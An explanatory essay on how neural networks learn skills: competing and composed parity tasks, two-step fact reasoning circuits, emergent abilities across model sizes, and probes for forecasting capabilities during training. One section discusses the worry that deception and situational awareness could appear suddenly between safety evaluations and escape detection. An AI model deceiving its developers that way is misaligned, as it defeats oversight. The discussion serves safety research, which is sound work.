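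When the two skills have frequencies of 1 and 0.1, with η = 1 and N₀ = 0, the network has learned 90 per cent of the common skill and 21 per cent of the rare one by t = 1.1. It takes 1.7 times as long, until t = 1.9, to learn 90 per cent of the rare skill. If N₀ is very large, the skills hardly affect each other and the ratio of the two learning times returns to 10.

The Domino model is the extreme case, with N₀ = 0 and frequencies that differ enormously. Each skill starts when the previous one is complete, and all take equally long to learn. This suggests that giving each skill its own weights would remove the delay. Liu and colleagues tested this with networks that had to square two numbers, one of which was zero in 99 per cent of the examples. Ordinary networks learned the two tasks in sequence, but networks divided into separate parts did not. Neither task depends on the other, so competition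 probably explains the sequence.

These models explain the order in which skills are learned better than they explain how each one forms. In the Geometry model, a skill is a single direction and has no interacting parts that must develop together. The domino effect is weaker when skills have similar frequencies. The model also produces it more reliably with SignGD than with Adam, the optimiser used in the original parity experiment.

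### A smooth total made of sudden gains

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, analysed skills that do not compete. Each input specifies which of several three-bit parities to compute. The k-th most common parity has a frequency pₖ proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α determines how quickly the frequencies fall. Skill k's strength Rₖ is a product of two weights and grows as

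Rₖ = 1 / (1 + (1/R₀ − 1)e^(−2ηpₖt))

where R₀ is the initial strength, full strength is 1 and η is the learning rate. This is the S-shaped curve from the two-weight model, slowed in proportion to the skill's rarity. For α = 0.6, the second skill takes 3 times as long as the first, and the fifth takes 13 times as long.

The model has the parities built in, but a real network has to learn which bits are relevant. Nam and colleagues estimated the extra delay from a network trained on a single skill, which learned about 22 times more slowly than the model. With this one correction, the model predicted when a two-layer network would begin to learn each of five skills under plain gradient descent on random samples. The network took longer than predicted to finish learning each skill, because several neurons contributed to it and learned at different speeds. In a transformer, the time at which each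 skill appeared also grew in proportion to k^(α+1).

The sudden gains add up to a smooth loss curve when there are many skills. By time T, the network has learned roughly the first k skills, where k^(α+1) is proportional to T. The remaining loss comes from the rarer skills, whose total frequency is proportional to k^(−α). The loss therefore falls as T^(−α/(α+1)). For α = 0.6, training ten times as long divides the loss by about 2.4.

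The first few skills still produce visible drops in the loss, but later ones overlap. If every skill starts at one ten-thousandth of its full strength, the eleventh is already more than half learned by the time the tenth reaches 90 per cent. Each later skill also contributes little to the total loss because it is rare.

In a strict domino sequence, the total loss would also fall smoothly, but faster. If skill k is fully learned after a time proportional to k, the loss falls as T^(−α), so for α = 0.6 it shrinks by a factor of about 4 with each tenfold increase in training. Liu and colleagues trained networks on 500 parity tasks with several settings of Adam. In the best-performing settings, the loss tended to fall at a rate between the two predictions, which suggests that the skills in those networks were neither fully independent nor strictly sequential.

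### Single tokens in language models

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, found a similar contrast in real text. They trained five language models with 124 million weights each, using different initial weights and data orders, and tracked the loss on one million individual tokens. The overall loss fell smoothly, but the loss on single tokens often dropped or rose suddenly. These changes were consistent across runs. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to its curve in another run than to 99.93 per cent of the other tokens' curves.

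A token's frequency accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in when the models learned it, with learning time measured in training steps on a logarithmic scale. The models' predictions most resembled plain token frequencies at around step 1,000, and later the statistics of sequences of two, three, four and five tokens, in that order.

Chang and colleagues argue that some abilities can be learned only after others, or at least only once the model has reached a particular state. Predictions of the same token improved suddenly at a similar time in every run, even though each run saw the data in a different random order. A special batch cannot explain this, so something in the model must have changed first.

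The weaker version of this conclusion is safer. In Nam and colleagues' model, each skill depends only on its own two weights, yet it still appears late, suddenly and at a predictable time. The changes before a skill appears may therefore be in its own unfinished circuit. The sudden increases in loss are better evidence that skills interact, because learning one skill would not damage another if they were independent. Induction heads, for example, made language models worse at predicting "Mrs Potter". But such interference doesn't show that one skill needs another.

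### Testing whether one skill builds on another

Replacing the later skill with an equally difficult but unrelated one can distinguish competition between skills from dependence of one skill on another. Liu and colleagues did this with a network that had to compute three equally frequent parities from 32 bits: x₁x₂, x₃x₄, and the product of all four of those bits. The network began to learn the four-bit parity rapidly as soon as it had mastered both pairs.

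Learning the pairs must have helped the network learn the third task, the four-bit parity. Competition could also explain why that task came last, because a four-bit parity has a weaker gradient at the start, so Liu and colleagues replaced it with x₅x₆x₇x₈, which is just as hard but shares no bits with the pairs. The network learned the replacement much later than the original, whereas competition alone should have delayed both equally.

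Hidden neurons that already responded to the first four bits probably helped the network learn the larger task. The easier tasks would then act like the lower steps of a staircase, even though they belong to separate outputs. The network probably did not use its answers to the pairs, because it has one hidden layer and produces all three answers side by side, so none of them can serve as an input to another.

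*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) builds its tasks from shared parts. Each task combines hidden parities using NAND, which returns 0 only if both inputs are 1. In a set of 32 tasks, one needed a parity of its own and another that it shared with other tasks. The loss on that task paused near half a bit after the network learned the task's own parity, then fell sharply when the network learned the shared one.

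Knowing one input to a NAND should leave an average uncertainty of half a bit, compared with 0.81 bits when both inputs are unknown. If the known input is 0, the answer is certainly 1, but if it is 1, the answer depends entirely on the other input, and these cases are equally common. Each part therefore lowers the loss, unlike in a single parity, and the network can add the parts one after another.

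*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) proposes that language models generally learn skills in a similar order, with composite tasks emerging no earlier than the simpler tasks they are built from. This order alone would not show that the composite tasks depend on the simpler ones, because composite tasks may also be rarer or harder. Showing dependence would require controls like Liu and colleagues' unrelated parity.

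### Two-step reasoning

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) studied a circuit in which one step clearly uses another's output. The model had to combine two facts without writing down the intermediate step. For example, from "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", it would have to conclude that Barack's wife was born in 1964. The training data were artificial facts about 2,000 entities. An eight-layer transformer saw all 40,000 single facts and about 274,000 two-step conclusions. Wang and colleagues kept 5 per cent of the facts out of the two-step examples.

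The network fitted the training data within about 14,000 steps, but its accuracy on new combinations of the other facts was then at most 9.2 per cent. This accuracy approached 100 per cent only after about 50 times as many steps. In the finished circuit, the lower layers retrieve the first fact and store the connecting entity, here Michelle. The upper layers combine that entity with the second relation, "was born in", to retrieve the answer.

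Wang and colleagues tracked when each half formed by translating the network's internal vectors into tokens and measuring how replacing those vectors changed the answer. The connecting entity was readable throughout the long delay before the network generalised. Its influence on the answer was small at first but grew during the delay, as the second step formed in the upper layers.

It makes sense that the first step develops early, because retrieving a single fact is useful by itself. But a network can learn both steps without this separate use. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two-step examples alone, and it still learned to answer new combinations, though later than a network that also saw single facts. Induction heads can likewise form on random tokens, where the previous-token head has no separate use.

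The first step was also less complete than it looked. Ye and colleagues could read the connecting entity correctly in 92 per cent of cases while the network was still memorising, but the vector for an entity differed depending on which fact had led to it. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the vector for an entity from one fact and inserted it into a question that reached the same entity through a different fact. These replacements succeeded more often as accuracy on new combinations rose. The lower layers had to represent each entity consistently before the upper layers could use it in new questions, so the two halves probably kept developing together after the first became readable.

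As in modular addition, weight decay favours the circuit over memorisation because the circuit stores less. Memorising everything requires storing about 314,000 facts and conclusions. The two-step circuit needs one copy of the facts in the lower layers and at most another in the upper layers, so it stores no more than 80,000 in total. Increasing the number of conclusions per fact widens this gap, and Wang and colleagues found that it also made the network generalise sooner.

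### Facts that the second step cannot reach

Even after two million training steps, the network never learned to combine the 5 per cent of facts it had seen only on their own. It could recall each of them, but only in the lower layers. The second step of the reasoning retrieves facts from the upper layers, and storing a second copy there would not have reduced the training loss. The circuit for that step therefore could not use these facts, even though the network had learned them.

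A comparison task supports this explanation. To determine which of two people was older, the network retrieved both ages at the same time in its lower layers and compared them in its upper layers. One copy of each fact was enough, and the network succeeded even with facts that had not appeared in any comparison during training.

Ye and colleagues found that the limitation applies to individual facts. With enough training, their network could use a fact it had seen only on its own as the first step of a question, but not as the second. When they removed particular facts from the second step of the training examples, the network failed on new questions that needed those facts as the second step, even though the facts still appeared as first steps. Its performance on other questions did not change.

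Reusing the same layers removes the need for a second copy. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) passed each input through the same four layers several times. These networks learned to combine facts they had seen only separately, but only after they were almost perfect on new combinations of facts they had seen combined. This took about 7,000 epochs with two passes and 2,000 with four. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which used as much computation as the two-pass network, never learned to combine facts it had seen only separately.

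Changing the training data can achieve the same result in an ordinary transformer. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) put a meaningless placeholder before copies of the single facts, so that each fact appeared in the position of the second step in a two-step question. In a smaller version of the task, with 200 entities, the network then learned to combine the held-back facts. It failed when only the held-back facts were copied in this format. Without any two-step examples, it could not combine even the other facts. The network therefore needed both two-step examples and a format shared by the facts in those examples and the held-back facts.

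## What the evidence implies for general capabilities

In 2022 Nanda warned, based on his work on grokking, that if most circuits form in phase changes, a large model's dangerous abilities might also emerge suddenly. His examples were deception and situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and that it is being trained. Developers could test for deception throughout training, but the tests would fail if a model went from no attempts to expert deception between two of them, without first deceiving badly.

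Nanda called this highly speculative and noted that such an ability may depend on many circuits, in which case it could develop gradually even if each circuit formed suddenly. Language models' overall loss behaves this way, since many sudden gains can add up to a smooth improvement.

The reply depends on the assumption that the circuits' contributions add up. Suppose instead that an ability needs ten circuits at once, and each works with probability q, independently of the others. The ability succeeds with probability q¹⁰, which is 3 per cent when q is 0.7, 35 per cent when q is 0.9 and 90 per cent when q is 0.99. In this case, needing many circuits makes the rise sharper. A developer could still get a warning by separately testing the skill each circuit provides, because these skills improve well before the whole ability does.

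The time available for such tests may be short. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads formed within about 2.5 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the tokens used to train OLMo 1B. Testing a model every 10 billion tokens could easily miss every intermediate stage. Other circuits take much longer to form. The two-step reasoning circuit needed about 50 times as many training steps as the network took to fit its training data.

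### General circuits from shallow ones

Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis*, described a more gradual route to general abilities, in which training combines shallow circuits that already help. Pope calls a circuit general if it gives the right answer on many training examples, whether or not it works on new ones. Suppose two attention heads have each memorised a different example. Each head is strengthened only by its own example, and updates from all the others tend to degrade it. Two examples would strengthen a single head that stored both answers, so training should come to favour it. Repeated mergers would produce increasingly general circuits.

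Pope's example is multiplication modulo 97. A shallow circuit that does ordinary multiplication gives the right answer whenever the product is below 97, or for about 7 per cent of pairs. A second shallow circuit could handle products from 97 to 193 by subtracting 97, and a third could handle the next range. Each circuit would reduce the loss by itself, and eventually they would merge into one that works out how many times to subtract 97.

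The rotation circuit that researchers later found in networks trained on modular addition only partly fits this account. It is general in Pope's sense, but it doesn't look like a merger of rules for different ranges of inputs, because each of its frequencies covers every pair of numbers.

In a comment on Pope's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah accepted that most networks probably combine shallow circuits, and thought this could explain their smooth loss curves. He suggested that grokking is the exception, happening when no slightly more general circuit is available, so the network has to go directly from memorising to the true answer. Later results on staircases and parities support this distinction.

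Shah also proposed testing whether the network has already found the general circuit and only needs to strengthen it. If so, raising the learning rate then should speed up the rest of training in proportion. A long series of mergers would be harder to speed up this way. Another commenter, Tom Lieberum, tried this on modular addition, and a tenfold increase cut the remaining time from about 1,700 steps to 150. No increase helped on rearrangements of five objects. In Pope's runs, the network generalised sooner at 50 times the usual rate but never fully generalised at ten times. Shah concluded that one cannot simply raise the learning rate once grokking starts. These quick experiments don't favour either account, because a higher learning rate can also destabilise what the network has already learned.

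### Algorithms with no useful halfway point

Combining shallow circuits requires each intermediate version to be useful, and some algorithms don't seem to have such versions. For example, the school method of multiplying 23 by 45 multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which takes four small products. Karatsuba's method needs only three: 2 × 4 = 8, 3 × 5 = 15 and (2 + 3) × (4 + 5) = 45. Subtracting 8 and 15 from 45 leaves 22, and the answer is 800 + 220 + 15 = 1,035. A circuit that dropped the school method's 3 × 4 before learning the rest of Karatsuba's method would answer 915. It seems that a network would have to get worse at multiplication before it could change methods.

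One reply is that a large network can hold both methods in separate weights and output a mixture:

a × (school method) + (1 − a) × (Karatsuba's method)

If both methods are correct, the mixture is correct for every value of a, so training can move a from 1 to 0 without raising the loss. The modular addition networks similarly moved from memorised answers to the rotation circuit while the training loss stayed low.

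This explains how a network could switch methods, but not how it would build the new one. Suppose Karatsuba's method is unfinished and its answer is wrong by e, so the mixture is wrong by (1 − a)e. If e = 1, the unfinished method's share (1 − a) is 0.1, and the loss is half the squared error, then the gradient towards reducing that share is 0.1 and the gradient towards correcting the method's answer is 0.01. Gradient descent would therefore mostly turn the new method off. The rotation circuit avoided this problem because it was useful while still weak and weight decay favoured it over memorisation.

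A more general reply is that a network with billions of weights will nearly always have some direction in which the loss falls. This is plausible for an untrained network, whose weights are independent of one another, but training makes them depend on one another. Similarly, changing any single connection in a finished memory chip does damage, even if adding a whole row and removing a column would improve the design. Even when a downhill path exists, it can be too flat to follow in practice, as when a network is trained to compute the parity of all n input bits.

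### Gradient descent and random mutation

Evolution produced the human brain's very general way of learning, and some people have asked why gradient descent seems to produce narrower circuits. One proposed answer is that evolution selects among random changes by their effects over a whole lifetime, so an adaptation that helps in many situations accumulates a large advantage. Gradient descent makes the change that most improves performance on individual examples at that moment, so it would pick up local patterns and miss general algorithms that help only when complete.

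The part about individual examples is weak, because gradients average over examples. A change that reduces the loss by 0.001 on each of a million examples lowers the average loss a thousand times as much as a change that reduces it by 1 on a single example. This is essentially Pope's reason for expecting training to favor general circuits. The part about completeness is stronger, since the gradient doesn't reflect a change's future benefits, but natural selection doesn't either.

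Gradient descent also has an advantage over mutation, which is that it can change several parts at once in a coordinated way. Suppose a network contains two identical modules, with strengths x and y, and its output is badly wrong whenever they differ. A simple loss with this property is

L = ½(1 − (x + y)/2)² + 50(x − y)²

At x = y = 0, the loss is 0.5. A mutation that raises x alone to 0.05 increases the loss to 0.60, so selection would reject it. A random mutation is unlikely to change both modules by the same amount. The gradient is equal for x and y, so one step of gradient descent can raise both to 0.05, which lowers the loss to 0.45.

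Mutation may almost never produce a circuit whose parts must all change together, but gradient descent may form one easily if a small change to all the parts at once already helps.

### Low-hanging fruit

*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* also starts from the shortsightedness of gradient descent but reaches a less limiting conclusion. On this account, training repeatedly learns whichever circuit most easily reduces the loss at that moment. If each weight had only two possible settings, guessing two separate ten-weight circuits one after the other would take up to 2,048 attempts, but guessing one indivisible twenty-weight circuit could take more than a million. Training should therefore favor a collection of shallow circuits over a single elegant algorithm, even when the two perform equally well.

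Real training does not guess weights this way, but the computation needed to learn sparse parity grows similarly when the parts have to develop together.

An experiment with images tested whether networks learn several solutions to the same task. Each image combined a handwritten digit with a pattern, either of which was enough to identify the correct label. The network learned to use both, at similar rates. After a network learns one solution, learning another can still reduce the loss. Suppose each circuit is certain about 90 per cent of the images and guesses among ten labels on the rest, which gives a loss of about 0.23. If the two circuits fail independently, together they have to guess on only 1 per cent, and the loss falls to 0.023. The experiment supports the idea of greedy learning when every circuit is useful by itself, but it doesn't test cases where one isn't.

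Greedy learning can also produce deep circuits. Once a network has learned several shallow circuits, a later circuit can use their outputs, and repeating this could produce an algorithm with many sequential steps, each within reach when the network learned it. The network that learned a four-bit parity much sooner after first learning two of its pairs is a small example of earlier learning making a harder circuit accessible, although it probably reused neurons rather than the parities it had already computed for the pairs.

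The post's own modular addition experiment is hard to reconcile with this account, because circuits for different frequencies often appeared in groups of two or three. Such groups should be uncommon if training found the circuits independently, one at a time. The post does not statistically analyze how often they occurred.

Gradient descent can therefore learn at least some general algorithms. They are easier to learn when intermediate steps also lower the training loss, and a broad collection of text probably provides many more such steps than a single artificial task does. This makes broad abilities more likely to develop gradually, though any particular one may not.

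### Jumps between model sizes

Much of the debate about sudden abilities compares models of different sizes rather than one model at different points in training. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, cite an example in which accuracy on three-digit addition was 1 per cent for a model with 6 billion weights, 8 per cent with 13 billion and 80 per cent with 175 billion.

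Models of different sizes are separate networks, each measured at the end of its training, so a jump in ability between them does not show that anything formed suddenly inside one of them. A circuit can also form suddenly during training without causing a jump between model sizes. Induction heads form abruptly, yet models of very different sizes end up with about the same amount of in-context learning.

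*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most jumps in ability between model sizes come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each token of a five-token answer right with probability p, which rises smoothly with size. If the errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p⁵, which stays close to zero until p is fairly high and then climbs steeply. The average number of wrong tokens, 5(1 − p), falls steadily as p rises.

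| Probability that a token is right | Probability that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

Schaeffer and colleagues used arithmetic tasks and the GPT-3 family to test whether apparent jumps in ability depend on how performance is scored. Accuracy jumped between model sizes, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly as the models grew. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92 per cent of the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores.

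Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic. A model that answers 2,724 instead of 9,724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They also point out that some tasks, such as French-to-English translation, showed jumps even on scores that give partial credit.

The metric argument is a better reason to think jumps are predictable than to think they are unimportant. Someone who relies on a model's sums needs every digit to be right, and a dangerous task with many steps requires every step to succeed. But if the probability of success on each step rises smoothly, researchers can predict the jump by measuring that probability in smaller models. The earlier calculation with ten circuits works the same way.

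Some jumps remain even when the score is continuous, as in experiments by Du and colleagues that Berti and colleagues describe. The experiments followed models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights through training. On several benchmarks, performance stayed near chance until the pretraining loss fell below a certain value and then improved, at about the same loss for all three sizes. Du and colleagues therefore proposed calling an ability emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it, a definition discussed in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). This definition covers both training time and model size, but researchers can find the threshold only from models that have already crossed it. Other work that Berti and colleagues cite found two models with matching losses but very different abilities, so the threshold may move when the data change.

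Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a reason why both sides of the debate over whether capabilities emerge suddenly with scale could be partly right. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using hundreds of random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, runs either handled the longer numbers well or mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained one model of each size could therefore see either a smooth curve or a sudden leap, depending on the seeds.

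The two groups of runs were still visible when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. This would make sense if the ability depends on a circuit that some runs complete and others don't, although the researchers did not look for one. There was also a real minimum size, since one-layer networks never generalised to longer numbers, however wide they were, and successful runs first appeared at three layers.

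Zhao and colleagues approximated the same experiment in a language model with half a billion weights. They reset its last attention layer and output layer, then trained it further with 80 seeds on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When 5 per cent of the data were questions, nearly all runs scored close to zero. At 10 per cent the runs split into two groups, and above 20 per cent all of them reached roughly the level of guessing or better. The two groups differed mainly in whether the model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. A jump on a broad benchmark can therefore come from one narrow skill that all the questions require.

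Sun and Wang analyzed more than 5,000 public models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks, according to Berti and colleagues. This is good evidence against the idea that abilities appear at the same size in all models. It is weaker evidence against sudden jumps within a single model family, because pooling models with different designs and training data would smooth out jumps that happen at different sizes.

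### Forecasting broad abilities

Several recent studies try to track a model's general performance using its internal activity. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a model in which each layer sends each token to a few of many small "expert" networks. They recorded which experts the model used for training examples whose loss had already levelled off. As training continued, different examples followed increasingly similar routes, and each example's route became more consistent from layer to layer. The similarity and consistency of the routes both correlated strongly with results on benchmarks for mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge.

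Li and colleagues also report that groups of test questions improved abruptly, at different times, well after the loss on related training data had flattened. Some of that abruptness comes from grouping the questions by when the model's answers became consistently correct, since each group's accuracy then had to settle at its final level at that time. The routing measures are more informative, but they were compared with performance at the same checkpoints and did not predict it in advance.

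Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from a language model's internal states as it processes a question whether it will answer correctly. They used checkpoints of OLMo 3 with 7 billion weights and six benchmarks covering mathematics, code, reasoning and general knowledge. Given one question that the model usually gets right and one that it usually gets wrong, the probe ranked them correctly 79 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for predictions from the loss and 50 per cent for guessing. A probe trained at step 200,000 still ranked 75 per cent of pairs correctly at the final checkpoint.

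The probe is useful for monitoring because it cuts an evaluation from about an hour to three minutes. It can't forecast what the model will learn, because it needs the later checkpoint's internal states. It could also rank questions well at every checkpoint just by detecting which ones are easy. When the researchers damaged a checkpoint by adding noise to its weights, the checkpoint's average score fell from 50 to 29 per cent, but the probe predicted a fall from 52 to only 46. The probe might therefore also underestimate a sudden gain in ability.

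Early checkpoints can also mislead because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and a checkpoint from the middle of a long run hasn't had that final phase. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models trained fully on 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken after the same number of tokens in a 160-billion-token run, and cautions against treating such checkpoints as substitutes for fully trained models.

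Only Howe made forecasts before the ability appeared and scored them on new runs. Those forecasts use the first part of the induction circuit to predict when the whole circuit will form, and they cover one ability in small models. Howe's attempts to go further mostly failed. In experiments on grokking, warning thresholds fitted to either modular arithmetic or image classification did not work for the other. A measure that required no knowledge of the circuit initially seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms on new runs and turned out to be responding largely to Howe's changes to the training procedure.

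To extend the method to a broad ability, researchers would need to know which internal part forms first, and nobody knows this for most of the abilities that concern developers. They would also need control runs like Howe's, in which the ability cannot develop, to measure how often the method gives false alarms. The developer of a leading model typically has one full training run and no such control.
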